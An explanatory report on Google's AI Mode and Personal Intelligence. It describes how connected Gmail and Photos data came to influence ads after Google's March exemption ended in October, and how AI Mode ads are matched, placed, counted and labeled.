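# Ads in Google's AI Mode for people who use Personal Intelligence

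## AI Mode, Personal Intelligence and search advertising

AI Mode is the part of Google Search that writes answers with links to web pages and takes follow-up questions. Personal Intelligence is an optional setting that lets AI Mode and some of Google's other AI services use the content of a person's Gmail, Google Photos and other Google apps. Google shows ads in AI Mode, as it does in the rest of Search. In March 2026 the company said that people who had connected their apps would see no ads in AI Mode. In October it confirmed that they would see ads, and changed its privacy policy so that data from those apps can influence ads.

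### AI Mode

Google's help page for AI Mode says the system divides a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at the same time, and combines the results into a single response. Google calls this query fan-out. A conventional search instead returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), a guide on the advertising trade site PPC Land, gives Google's example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The system searches separately for how to choose a herbicide, remove weeds without chemicals and prevent new ones. Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, has put the number of searches behind one answer at tens, hundreds or even thousands.

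A version of Gemini, Google's family of large language models, generates these searches and then writes the answer, using pages that Search has just fetched as well as what the model retained from its training. Rijo cites experiments by the agency DEJAN suggesting that AI Mode uses a faster, lower-quality retrieval system than full Search. Google has not confirmed this. When the system's confidence in an answer is too low, AI Mode may show a set of links instead.

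Each follow-up question in AI Mode builds on the ones before it. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a paper from when AI Mode was still a test, gives the example of a user who asks for a comparison of cats and dogs and then asks "Which one lives longer?" The system carries the animals over from the first question. Google warned that AI Mode may lose context after several follow-ups, or apply earlier context to a question that the user meant as a fresh start. This context is important for advertising because a later question may not name its subject, and nobody could match an ad to "Which one lives longer?" without the rest of the conversation.

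AI Mode differs from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear automatically among ordinary search results when Google's systems predict that one would help. Users open AI Mode themselves, through its own tab or web address. It answers a wider range of questions with more advanced models, so the same query may bring a different answer and different links. The two products have become more closely linked, however. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 19, 2026) describes a change that lets people type a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. In July, Google's chief executive described the two as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

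The Gemini app is a general AI assistant that people use outside Search. It passed a billion monthly users in the autumn of 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Personal Intelligence works in both the app and AI Mode, but a promise about ads in AI Mode does not automatically cover the app.

AI Mode began on March 5, 2025, as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. By May 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users worldwide, and its queries had more than doubled every quarter, according to *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026). Rijo gives a much lower daily figure of more than 75 million for February 2026, but a monthly count includes people who used the service only once, and AI Mode grew fast in the three months between the two figures.

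People also search differently in AI Mode. Mohan, a Google vice president for data science, reported that the average AI Mode query in the United States was three times as long as a traditional one, and that over six months queries about planning had grown 80% faster than AI Mode queries overall. Longer queries usually reveal more about what someone wants, and people planning a trip or a renovation are often about to spend money. These queries would therefore be useful for targeting ads even if AI Mode had no access to anyone's email.

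### Personal Intelligence

AI Mode can tailor its answers even if the user hasn't connected any apps. Google says that if an adult has search history and personalized recommendations turned on, Personal Intelligence refers to their earlier searches and their activity in Search and Maps. Connecting other Google apps goes further, because it lets Search read what is in them. These connections stay off until the user turns them on.

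Gmail and Google Photos were the first apps that users could connect to Personal Intelligence in AI Mode. A typical Gmail account holds receipts, flight confirmations and hotel bookings, and a photo library shows where a family has been and what it did there. Google's announcement, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, gives the example of a person who needs a coat for an upcoming trip. The person doesn't have to name the destination, because AI Mode can learn from a flight confirmation in Gmail that the trip is to Chicago in March. It also considers the brands the person prefers, and suggests windproof, versatile coats in a matching style.

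The user in this example never typed the useful fact, that they will soon be somewhere cold and windy. The system inferred it from an airline's email. Connected data in the full sense includes such inferences, along with summaries and excerpts, as well as the emails and photos from which the system draws them.

A person's account often holds more than a language model can process at once. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands availability of its Personal Intelligence tool* (2026) gives the limit for the Gemini 3 models as one million tokens (short fragments of text). To work within this limit, Google uses a method called context packaging, in which the system selects the items most relevant to the question and the model analyzes only those. Gemini therefore does not go through the whole inbox for every answer, even when Gmail is connected. In the coat example, the flight confirmation is relevant,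 but a message from the dentist presumably is not.

Google's examples often involve shopping. The January post gives a first-person account of looking for sneakers, getting a suggestion from a brand bought before, and buying the pair at once. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) adds a handbag with metal fittings that match a new pair of gold shoes, and a layover meal that leaves time for the walk between gates. Google presented none of these suggestions as ads, but picking out a product that a particular person is likely to buy is much the same service that advertisers pay for.

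Personal Intelligence can make wrong inferences about a user. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent goes there out of love for a son. Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, also warned that the system may struggle with changes in relationships, such as a divorce, and may connect unrelated topics. A user can correct such a mistake in an answer with a sentence, but an ad based on the same inference would repeat it.

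Woodward's post of January 14, 2026, introduced the feature in the Gemini app as a beta for US subscribers to the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, which then cost $19.99 and $249.99 a month. In the app, it could draw on Google Workspace (which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive), Photos, YouTube watch history and the Search services, including Maps, Shopping and Flights, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini rolling out ‘Personal Intelligence’ beta*. Google added the feature to AI Mode on January 22 for the same group of subscribers, but only in English and with only Gmail and Photos available to connect.

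On March 17 Google opened Personal Intelligence to free users in the United States. It was available in AI Mode that day and rolled out more gradually in the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome. Google also said that month that people with connected apps would see no ads in AI Mode. On May 19 the company extended the feature in AI Mode to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, again without requiring a subscription, and said users would soon be able to connect Calendar as well as Gmail and Photos. Users had to be 18 or older, and the US launches had covered only personal Google accounts, not Workspace accounts provided by an employer or school.

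In *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, Stein (2026) announced the latest expansion on November 23, which adds connections to Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app. The Wallet connection began rolling out that day and the other two were to follow within weeks, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). With Wallet connected, AI Mode can suggest where to cut everyday spending or which linked card earns the best rewards. It can read account information but cannot move, manage or invest the money. The Drive connection adds documents, spreadsheets and PDFs, which Google suggests using to prepare for tax season. The Gemini connection will let people carry an idea from a chat in the app into AI Mode.

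Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, notes that Wallet reached the Gemini app a little over a week before AI Mode, about the same gap as in January. The order of events matters more than the gap, because Google confirmed that ads were coming to people with connected apps before it began inviting people to connect spending records and tax papers. These are more sensitive than a receipt for shoes.

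AI Mode has a billion monthly users, but only those who opt in have connected anything, so the number whose email or photos are open to Search may be far smaller. According to Google's help page, a person who connects Workspace and Photos gives access to all Search services, not just AI Mode, including Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles), Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate.

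### How Google sells a search ad

Google chooses search ads through an automatic, almost instant auction each time someone searches. Advertisers choose keywords in advance and set a bid, which is the most they will pay for one click. According to Google's guide for advertisers, the system first finds all the ads whose keywords match the search. It then removes those that cannot run, for instance because they target another country or break a policy. Each remaining ad gets a score called Ad Rank, and only ads with a high enough score may appear. Each location on the page, such as the top, has its own auction.

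Besides the bid, the score includes the quality of the ad and the page it links to, including how useful and relevant they are, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. A company can therefore beat a higher bidder if its ad suits the search better. An ad must also meet minimum quality thresholds.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why Google would want to consider more than the bid. Suppose a maker of light raincoats bids $4 a click, and one in every hundred people who see its ad will click on it. A maker of windproof winter coats bids $3, and two in every hundred will click. Each showing of the raincoat ad is worth at most 4 cents to Google on average ($4 × 0.01), and each showing of the winter coat ad at most 6 cents ($3 × 0.02). The winter coat ad is worth more despite the lower bid because it is a better match. The real score includes other factors, and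 the winner often pays less than its maximum bid.

These advertisers pay by the click, so Google earns more from them when people click more often or when each click costs more. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% and the cost per click rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026. A better guess at what a person wants could increase both the number of clicks and the amount advertisers bid for each one.

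The ad auction already allows for information about the person. Google says the context that feeds into Ad Rank includes the search terms, the person's location, the device, the time of day, the other results on the page, and "other user signals and attributes." The last item is so broad that Google could apparently use connected data without creating a new kind of auction, if it decided to allow this.

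### Contextual and personalized ads

Google chooses contextual ads for the subject of the question or answer they appear with, and personalized ads partly for what it knows about the person who sees them. Google's *Ad Manager and Ad Exchange program policies*, the company's rules for publishers that carry its ads, define an ad as personalized if previously collected or historical data "determine or influence" its selection. Examples of such data include earlier searches, visits to websites and apps, location and demographic details. Non-personalized ads use the terms of the current query, the content of the current page, and a rough current location such as a city.

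Past data can influence the choice of an ad, and so make the ad personalized, without being the main reason for the choice. Suppose a person asks AI Mode to recommend a winter coat. If Google shows a winter coat ad that it would have shown to anyone who asked, the ad is contextual. If Google chooses among several coat makers and favors the brand that this person bought last year, the ad is both contextual and personalized. A company that describes an ad as relevant to the question has therefore not ruled out that personal data helped to choose it.

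Contextual and personalized ads are even harder to tell apart in a conversation. Under Google's rules, an ad based on the current query is contextual, and an ad based on previous queries is personalized. This is clear enough when each search stands alone, but in AI Mode the opening question is a previous query that also gives the latest question its meaning. If someone asks about flights to Chicago and then asks what to pack, an ad for windproof coats draws on both questions, and it is unclear from the definition whether the first question counts as history or as context.

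## What Google said in March and confirmed in October

### The March statement

Search Engine Land, a news site for search marketers, reported Google's March statement when Google opened Personal Intelligence to free users in the United States. Mean CEO's *Google says AI Mode stays ad-free for Personal Intelligence users*, a post on a blog for startup founders, relays that report. It says Google told the site that AI Mode was showing no ads to people with connected apps, and that this was not changing "right now." Google was still testing ads in AI Mode on other US users.

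Mean CEO quotes only the words "right now" from Google's statement and does not name the spokesperson. "Ad-free" is the blogger's label, perhaps borrowed from Search Engine Land. The post seems to date from May or later, because it cites AI Mode's billion monthly users. It is reasonable evidence of what Google told a reporter, but poor evidence of the exact wording. The wording matters because "stays ad-free", unlike "no ads right now", sounds like a lasting feature of the product.

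The exemption was also narrower than the headline suggests. It covered only AI Mode, so someone who had connected Gmail would presumably still have seen ads on an ordinary results page. As Mean CEO reports Google's statement, the exemption applied only to people who had connected an app, so it left out those whose answers AI Mode tailored using only their search history.

According to Mean CEO, Google hinted that ads might eventually reach connected users too, and that the ads' relevance would depend on the query, the response and the person's interests.

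In an interview that month, Google senior vice president Nick Fox said the company was "not ruling out" ads in the Gemini app and that lessons from ads in AI Mode would "likely carry over" to it, according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. He gave no timetable. Briefly's *Google is not ruling out ads in Gemini*, a summary of the same interview, quotes Fox's confidence that Google could build "incredibly useful, relevant ads" in AI search. Fox also called personalization "the holy grail of Search" and described Personal Intelligence as game-changing, though he was talking about better answers, not ads. Still, the interview showed that Google wanted AI search to be more personal and to carry ads.

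### From March to October

Google had been calling its AI Mode ads a test since before Personal Intelligence existed. MediaPost's *Google Begins Displaying Ads In 'AI Mode'* reports that in 2025 Greg Sterling, co-founder of the research firm Near Media, saw ads in Google's experimental Labs interface while searching for a heating and air-conditioning company. Brodie Clark, a search consultant, then found them outside Labs while searching for a plumber. A Google spokesperson said the ads were part of a test that had been running for several months, though marketing experts thought the number of ads was steadily rising.

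The March exemption therefore divided users during a test. At first it could apply only to people in the United States. On May 19 Google announced the international expansion of Personal Intelligence, which greatly increased the number of people who could connect their apps. The next day, in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), Google announced new ad formats for AI Mode, again as tests, and expanded a pilot program called Direct Offers.

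If the exemption still held in May, these two announcements conflicted, because everyone who accepted the invitation to connect an app would not have seen the new ads. The more popular Personal Intelligence became, the more the exemption would have cost Google. It is unclear when Google ended the exemption, but the first signs came in mid-October.

On October 16 a new version of Google's privacy policy took effect, with an exception that lets data from Gmail, Drive and Photos influence ads if a person has made it available to certain other Google services. The next morning the German trade site Dr. Web published Dobler (2026), *Google testet AI-Mode-Anzeigen mit Daten aus Gmail und Fotos* ("Google tests AI Mode ads with data from Gmail and Photos"), which described a test of ads that use hints from Gmail, Calendar and Photos.

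Wider coverage began on October 23. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, credits the site Android Authority with spotting the new policy wording first. In Android Authority's article, *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, Sood (2026) wrote that Google could use the information to personalize ads. In Sood's example, someone asks for restaurants near a hotel they have booked, and Search might find the reservation in Gmail and suggest places nearby. Sood left open whether the same information would influence the ads.

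Later that day, the headline of Sattelberg (2026), *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data if Personal Intelligence is enabled*, changed "could" to "will," although both writers were describing the same policy. Such a policy shows what Google allows itself to do, and the headline goes further by stating what Google will do.

### The October confirmation

Google's confirmation came in a reply to the technology site Ars Technica. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search Could Be* (2026), a roundup of October 25, paraphrases the spokesperson as saying that if someone chooses to bring personal data into an AI search tool, the ads Google shows them could draw on it. The spokesperson also said that Google is not scanning people's entire inboxes to feed their advertising profiles.

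Slashdot does not name the spokesperson or quote the reply. It does quote Digital Trends, which reports that AI Mode can show sponsored results alongside an answer that used Gmail, and that Google says the personalized ads relate to the subject of the question and answer.

The meaning of the reply is clearer than its wording, as with the March statement. The main point is unlikely to be a misunderstanding, because it matches the new privacy policy.

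### Three separate claims

Coverage of the change often conflates three claims: that people with connected apps see ads in AI Mode, that those ads are personalized, and that connected data helps choose them. An ad can be personalized without connected data. Suppose a woman who has connected Gmail asks AI Mode to recommend a coat. If she sees an ad for a brand because she searched for it last week, the ad is personalized even though Google didn't use her email. Connected data would have helped choose the ad if, for example, Google showed her windproof coats because of a flight confirmation in her inbox.

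| Claim | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| People with connected apps see ads in AI Mode | Google denied it for the time being | Google confirmed it by implication |
| Those ads are personalized | With no ads, there was nothing to personalize; Google hinted that future ads might reflect interests | Google confirmed that they can be |
| Connected data helps to choose the ads | The privacy policy then in force ruled this out for Gmail, Drive and Photos | Google confirmed that it could; Dobler reported a test |

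In March Google directly denied only that connected users were seeing ads. While that was true, no ad in AI Mode could have used their email, because they were shown none. The denial did not include a promise to keep connected data out of any ads Google introduced later. That assurance came from the privacy policy.

In October the spokesperson addressed connected data directly, saying it "could" influence ads. The reply also implied that connected users see ads, since their data cannot influence ads that Google doesn't show them. Google confirmed only that it may use connected data in this way, and Dobler's report of a test is the best evidence that it has started.

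Someone who had followed Google closely might have expected ads to reach connected users, and even to be personalized, given the March hint about interests. But Google can learn a person's interests from past searches without reading their email, so the use of connected data was the surprise in October. It is the most serious of the three changes for anyone who has connected an inbox.

### Who is affected, and what Google has explained

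The new rule applies to everyone who has chosen to make their data available to other Google services. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net, 2026) notes that the exception does not cover people who have not made that choice. The rule also applies outside the United States. On November 1, people could turn on Personal Intelligence in Search in countries and territories including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau.

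If Dobler is right that Google is running a test, many connected users may not have seen these ads yet. It is safer to say that Google no longer exempts these people from ads than to say that all of them now get ads chosen with the help of their email. The test group may well grow. Google said on its earnings call that it would show more ads, more often, in AI Mode, according to *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026).

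Google has defended the change but doesn't appear to have explained why the exemption ended. Digital Trends, as quoted by Slashdot, lists three points in Google's defense: connecting apps is optional, advertisers cannot see the content, and sensitive topics such as health are off-limits. These points bear on whether the practice is acceptable, but Google could have made the same points in March, when it chose not to show ads to connected users.

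Google may have included connected users to earn more from AI Mode. In late October it gave weaker earnings from AI Mode as one reason for slower growth in Search revenue, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. But that is a reason to want more ads in AI Mode generally, and Google may have had other reasons for including connected users, such as having finished a stage of testing.

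### What kind of commitment "ad-free" was

Whether Google went back on its word depends on whether it was describing a test, announcing a plan or making a promise in March. If it was describing a test, it was only saying who saw ads at the time, which could later change without Google having done anything wrong. If it was announcing a plan, it was also saying what it intended, and it misled people if it already intended something else. If it made a promise, it was obliged to keep it even if its plans changed.

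The reported wording best fits a description of a test. Google had already called its AI Mode ads a test, and leaving some users out is a normal part of testing. "Currently" and "right now" limit the statement to the present. Saying that something is not changing right now implies that no change is imminent, but it doesn't indicate how long that will last.

Mean CEO's post also describes the exemption as temporary, calling it a "staging decision" that will probably not last forever. It argues that Google was giving up some ad revenue for a while to win people's trust, because adding ads later would be easier than making people forget intrusive ones. This is one blogger's theory of Google's motives, but it shows that a reader could learn about the statement from the press and still expect ads.

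The same post also shows why other people might have thought Google was making a promise. Its title includes "stays ad-free," and only the body describes the arrangement as a "temporary emotional contract" in which users give access to their data and Google does not immediately make money from it.

### Did Google break a promise?

The argument that Google broke a promise has four premises: Google told people that those who connected their apps would see no ads in AI Mode; people were entitled to rely on this when deciding whether to connect; Google then began to show them ads; and they had not agreed to the change in the meantime.

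As far as the reports show, Google said that connected users were seeing no ads at the time. It did not say that they never would. Summarizing the statement as "would see no ads" is natural, but it turns a remark about the present into one about the future.

Most of the disagreement is over whether people could rely on the statement. Google's defenders can point to the words "right now," the hint in the March report that ads might come later, and Fox's enthusiasm for ads in AI search. The hint is more relevant than Fox's remarks because it was specifically about people who had connected their email. Fox's "not ruling out" was about the Gemini app, and Fox's confidence about ads in AI search did not specifically concern those users.

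Critics can reply that the context of the statement matters as well as its wording. Google made it while inviting millions of people to connect their inboxes, and its announcement described Personal Intelligence as designed around "transparency, choice and control." An app, once connected, also stays connected until the user removes it. A comparable case would be a gym that tells new members, as they sign a contract with no end date, that it isn't charging for parking right now. If the gym started charging seven months later, it would not have broken a promise, but members might fairly complain that free parking helped persuade them to join and that the gym knew it might not last.

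This reply shows that Google could have been more forthcoming, for instance by telling people, when they connected an app, that ads might follow. But it doesn't make Google's statement a promise, and anyone who relied on "right now" for seven months was assuming more than Google had said.

The premise that Google began to show these people ads accurately describes its new position, though few of them may have seen one. Whether they had agreed to this is harder to judge, because it depends on what Google told them both when they connected their apps and when it changed the policy. Their agreement matters only if Google had made a commitment that they could release it from, and the reported wording was not much of a commitment.

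Critics have a stronger case that Google broke a promise when they point to its old privacy policy. Until October 16, Google said there, without "currently" or "right now," that it did not show personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, calls this one of the company's longest-standing privacy promises and says Google has now created a loophole in it. That complaint would stand even if Google had never exempted anyone from ads in AI Mode.

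In Google's defense, the assurance still holds for people who have not connected their apps, and a company can revise its policy as long as it follows the old one until the new one takes effect. Dobler's report came one day after the new policy took effect, which is consistent with Google having waited until then to start the test. If Google had used hints from Gmail to choose ads any earlier, it would have broken its own published rule.

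## How ads are chosen, placed and labeled in AI Mode

Ads in AI Mode usually appear below the written answer, in a block labeled "Sponsored." Some are text ads like those on an ordinary results page, and others are rows of products with pictures and prices. Google has also put ads inside answers, and since late October 2026 it has shown ads with answers to follow-up questions. People with connected apps can presumably now see any of these ads.

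### From the first test to follow-up ads

Google (2025) announced on May 21 that it was starting to test ads in AI Mode, "below and integrated into" the answers. In its example, someone asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources. AI Mode replies with a step-by-step guide, and Google may add an ad for a website builder because it is one way to build the site, even though the person didn't ask for a product. The test ran only in the United States, on computers and phones, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop*.

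Google soon began presenting the ads to agencies. In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Pitching AI Mode Ads To Advertisers* reported that the trade magazine AdAge had obtained slides listing two formats, text ads and shopping ads, for searches in English in the United States. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode is still testing showing ads in search results* says the ads people saw outside Labs that November were at the very end of the page, below the answer and its ordinary links. Google had recently made it easier to hide sponsored results in conventional search, but 9to5Google saw no button for doing so in the pictures from AI Mode.

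On May 20, 2026, Google announced two formats that bring ads closer to the answer. In a Conversational Discovery ad, Gemini writes the ad to suit one person's question. In Google's example, someone wants their house to smell like a spa or a rainy forest without much upkeep, and sees an ad that highlights a product's relevant features. A Highlighted Answer is a paid entry in a list of recommendations, such as language apps for an upcoming trip. Both formats include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer," a passage about the product that Gemini writes and Google displays beside the advertiser's material.

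Google also said that Direct Offers, which are deals from retailers, would now appear in the AI Mode response itself. It had been piloting them since January with brands such as Chewy and Gap. It planned to have Gemini bundle products to suit a particular search, and to let travel companies such as Booking and Expedia show people special offers as they plan trips.

Juozas Kaziukenas, a New York entrepreneur, asked AI Mode for coffeemaker recommendations and found a sponsored listing among the ordinary ones. *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (MediaPost, 2026) identifies it as a Highlighted Answer. In September, Google tested a plainer format that resembles the answer even more closely, with ordinary-looking links in sentences under a "Sponsored" label (Schwartz, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, 2026). Barry Schwartz, who edits the search news site Search Engine Roundtable,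 tried a similar query and got only the usual ads below the answer, so Google was apparently showing the new format to only some users.

On October 28, Google expanded ads in AI Mode beyond the United States for the first time. It added Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore, and said that Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom would follow before the end of the year. Rijo (2026) points out in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* that the first ten are the countries where Google had put ads inside AI Overviews in December 2025, except Indonesia. The three later additions would bring the total to 14, including the United States, while AI Mode operates in more than 200 countries and territories. Personal Intelligence is available almost as widely, so in most places where people can connect an inbox,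 nobody sees ads in AI Mode because Google doesn't sell them there yet.

The same announcement introduced follow-up ads, which Google calls multiturn ads, in the United States. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, reports seeing them on November 6 and getting more on the third and fourth follow-up questions. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, describes the exchange in Schwartz's screenshot. Schwartz had asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode named five phones, compared them in a table and asked whether Schwartz used an iPhone or an Android. Below that were ads for four phones, three from Samsung and one from Motorola. Schwartz mentioned liking iPhones and asked whether the iPhone Duo needed a case. AI Mode recommended getting one, suggested two of Apple's and named two other makers. Four more product ads followed. The first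 was for a $45.99 case from Vyrloom, which is not among the makers Rijo lists from the answer.

A "Sign in" button in the corner of the screenshot indicates that Schwartz was not signed in to a Google account, so Google could not have used connected apps to choose these eight ads. They show how many ads a conversation can now hold, but they don't show what someone with a connected inbox would see.

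A few days later, the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted screenshots of a conversation about golf shoes, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*. The answer ended with questions about sizes and spikes, followed by four sponsored pairs of shoes, all at sale prices. Two of the cards had a location pin for a town in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, so Google may have used the person's location, though a rough location alone would not make the ads personalized.

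### Which campaigns qualify

Advertisers set up a campaign in Google Ads rather than buying space in AI Mode separately, and the type of campaign determines which searches it can reach. From the first test, Google accepted the campaign types that let its own systems do most of the matching between ads and searches.

| Type of campaign or keyword | How it finds searches | Where it can appear in AI Mode |
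|---|---|---|
| Performance Max | Google automates the campaign and runs it across its services | Eligible since the 2025 test |
| Shopping | Google matches the retailer's product data to searches | Eligible since the 2025 test |
| Search, with broad match or AI Max | Google looks for related searches, even if they don't contain the keyword | Eligible since the 2025 test |
| Search, with exact or phrase match | The search must have, or include, the meaning of the keyword | Eligible only when the person clearly wants to buy something |

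Exact and phrase match give advertisers the most control over where their ads appear. Google began testing them in AI Mode in September 2026, according to *Google tests traditional Search campaigns in AI Mode* (Adegbola, 2026). By late October they were eligible in both AI Mode and AI Overviews, but Google updated only a help page and did not mention the change in that day's announcement. Schwartz noticed it five weeks later, after an advertiser posted about it, and Google confirmed it was live (*Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*, 2026).

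Exact and phrase match keywords can now reach AI Mode queries such as "pool vacuum cleaners", Google's example, but remain ineligible for broader, exploratory questions. Previously, advertisers who used only these stricter match types in effect stayed out of AI Mode. They can no longer stay out this way for searches where people are closest to buying, which are usually the ones advertisers most want.

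### Matching an ad to a conversation

Advertisers can choose a keyword like "pool vacuum cleaners", but it is much harder for them to predict all the long questions that might lead someone to want one. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. The question doesn't mention a product, but the AI-written answer suggests removing debris or vacuuming the pool. Google's system uses the question and answer together to detect that the person might buy something, and it can then show an ad for a pool vacuum cleaner.

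An ad can appear inside the overview only if Google finds a commercial purpose and a good ad that is relevant to both the question and the answer. The ad must also win the auction. Google says this is why it requires the more automated campaign types for such questions, since few advertisers would have chosen a keyword for a question about a green pool.

That explanation dates from July 2026 and covers only AI Overviews. Google has since rewritten the page to include AI Mode, and the page still uses the phrase "contextual matching" for ads on exploratory questions, so the method is probably much the same in both. If so, the choice of ad depends partly on the answer. An answer that recommends only a change of chemicals instead of a vacuum, for example, would suit ads from different companies. For people with connected apps, the answer may also include information from their email.

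PPC News Feed, a digest for advertisers, reports that Google matches ads in AI Mode to the full context of the conversation rather than to a single query. Google itself is less definite, saying that ads can appear when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance," including across follow-up questions (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*).

The iPhone case example in Schwartz's test doesn't show whether AI Mode uses more than the latest question to choose ads. The follow-up question named both the phone and the case, so a system that used only that question could have found the same ads. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives a hypothetical example that would be better evidence, in which someone searches for a laptop and then asks AI Mode to keep only the models under $1,000. If a laptop ad appears with the second answer, the system must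 have taken the subject from the first question or from the new answer.

### What advertisers can neither refuse nor see

Google automatically includes companies with an eligible campaign in AI Mode and gives them no way to opt out of AI Mode alone. For example, a shop in Nairobi that had been advertising on ordinary Google searches could have its ads appear beside AI-written answers after October 28. To avoid this, the shop would have to give up campaigns that also bring in customers from the rest of Search.

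Google's July help page set out similar terms for AI Overviews. Advertisers could not target the overviews specifically or opt out of appearing in them, and they got no separate report on how their ads performed there. Google counted these ads as "Top Ads," along with those at the top of an ordinary results page. It said it was still learning what reporting should look like for the new format.

Rijo reports that Google doesn't break down figures for follow-up ads by turn of the conversation. Suppose Vyrloom paid for a click on its $45.99 case. The company could not tell from Google's reports whether the click came after an opening question or a third follow-up, or whether people in longer conversations were more likely to buy. It also could not bid only on later questions, when someone may be closer to a purchase.

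These limits also reduce what the public can learn. If advertisers could see AI Mode separately in their accounts, thousands would know how often their ads ran there, and some would talk about it. Most of the evidence now comes from screenshots people post and from companies that run searches in bulk and count the ads.

### How often ads appear

SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking tools, did the largest of these counts. It ran 50,032 commercial keywords through AI Mode in the United States and collected the results on June 30, 2026. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* (2026) reports that text ads appeared for 14,733 of the keywords, or 29.45%. Of the answers with ads, 71.1% had two and the rest had one, or about one text ad for every two keywords tested.

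Ads were more common on keywords with a higher cost per click. They appeared on 24.33% of keywords below $2, 32.45% of those between $2 and $10, and 53.56% of those at $10 or above. Ad frequency did not vary similarly with search volume, but it varied greatly by subject, with ads on 72.38% of pet keywords and 2.64% of healthcare keywords. According to its July help page, Google did not allow ads inside AI Overviews for healthcare, finance, gambling, alcohol, politics and other sensitive subjects. A similar rule in AI Mode would explain the low healthcare figure, but SE Ranking suggests that weak commercial demand may also play a part.

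SE Ranking's figure of nearly a third does not measure how often ads appear across all AI Mode answers. SE Ranking selected its keywords because they were likely to trigger text ads, as Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Ads Rarely Match The Sources It Cites* explains, and it took about 2,500 from each of 20 subjects regardless of how popular the subject was. A random sample of what people ask would include many questions unrelated to anything advertisers sell. SE Ranking also sells a tool for tracking ads in AI Mode, so it benefits if those ads seem important.

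In other respects the study probably counted too few ads. It left out product carousels, which make up many of the ads in the screenshots above, so it would have counted no ads in Schwartz's conversation about phones, where all eight were product listings. It also looked at only one answer per keyword, so it could not have found follow-up ads even if Google had already launched them. Google has since let exact and phrase match campaigns into AI Mode and promised investors more ads there. The 29% figure is best read as the rate of text ads on one set of promising keywords on one day, before Google's autumn expansion.

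*Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports a newer count of ads in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT, covering five shopping categories at the start of the holiday shopping season. Clothing and electronics led in Google's AI answers, while pets led in SE Ranking's data. The two counts covered different sets of subjects, so they don't necessarily conflict.

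The number of ads in a single answer also seems to have grown. In early November, the website Search Engine Watch published a screenshot by Sachin Patel with four ads in one AI Mode answer. Schwartz had generally seen one or two, sometimes three, but wasn't sure that four was new. Four would match ordinary search, where Google has shown up to four ads together since 2016. Rijo's report on the golf shoes cites an analyst who counted four separate ad placements in one response. A placement is an ad space that can hold several products, so this count isn't directly comparable to Patel's.

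Four ads take up more of the reader's attention in AI Mode than on a page full of other products. Productrise, a company that tracks unpaid product listings, compared more than 100,000 identical shopping searches in AI Mode and standard Google search over three weeks in July. Standard search showed at least one product for about 88% of the searches, and AI Mode for about 23%, according to PPC Land (2026). When products appeared, standard search showed an average of 22.5 and AI Mode 4.3. The comparison counted listings, not ads, but it suggests that a shopper in AI Mode may see few unpaid alternatives next to four sponsored products.

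### How clear the "Sponsored" label is

Google promises that ads in AI Mode will be "clearly labeled." Every format described here includes the word "Sponsored," but the label is clear only if readers can tell from it exactly which items are paid placements.

The ad block below the answer does fairly well on this test, though its heading is less clearly an ad. In the golf shoe conversation, the answer had clearly ended, and one "Sponsored" label stood above the heading and four product cards. But the heading was written for someone exploring these shoes and introduced "some options available from local retailers" in the same helpful tone as the answer, even though two of the four cards showed no location. Someone who missed the small label could mistake the heading for more of AI Mode's answer.

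That conversation also showed ads in a less obvious place. The source cards under the answer led to Google's own product database rather than to a shoe company or a store. Clicking on one opened a panel with more paid listings, labeled "Sponsored Stores," so readers would see these ads when they checked where the answer got its information.

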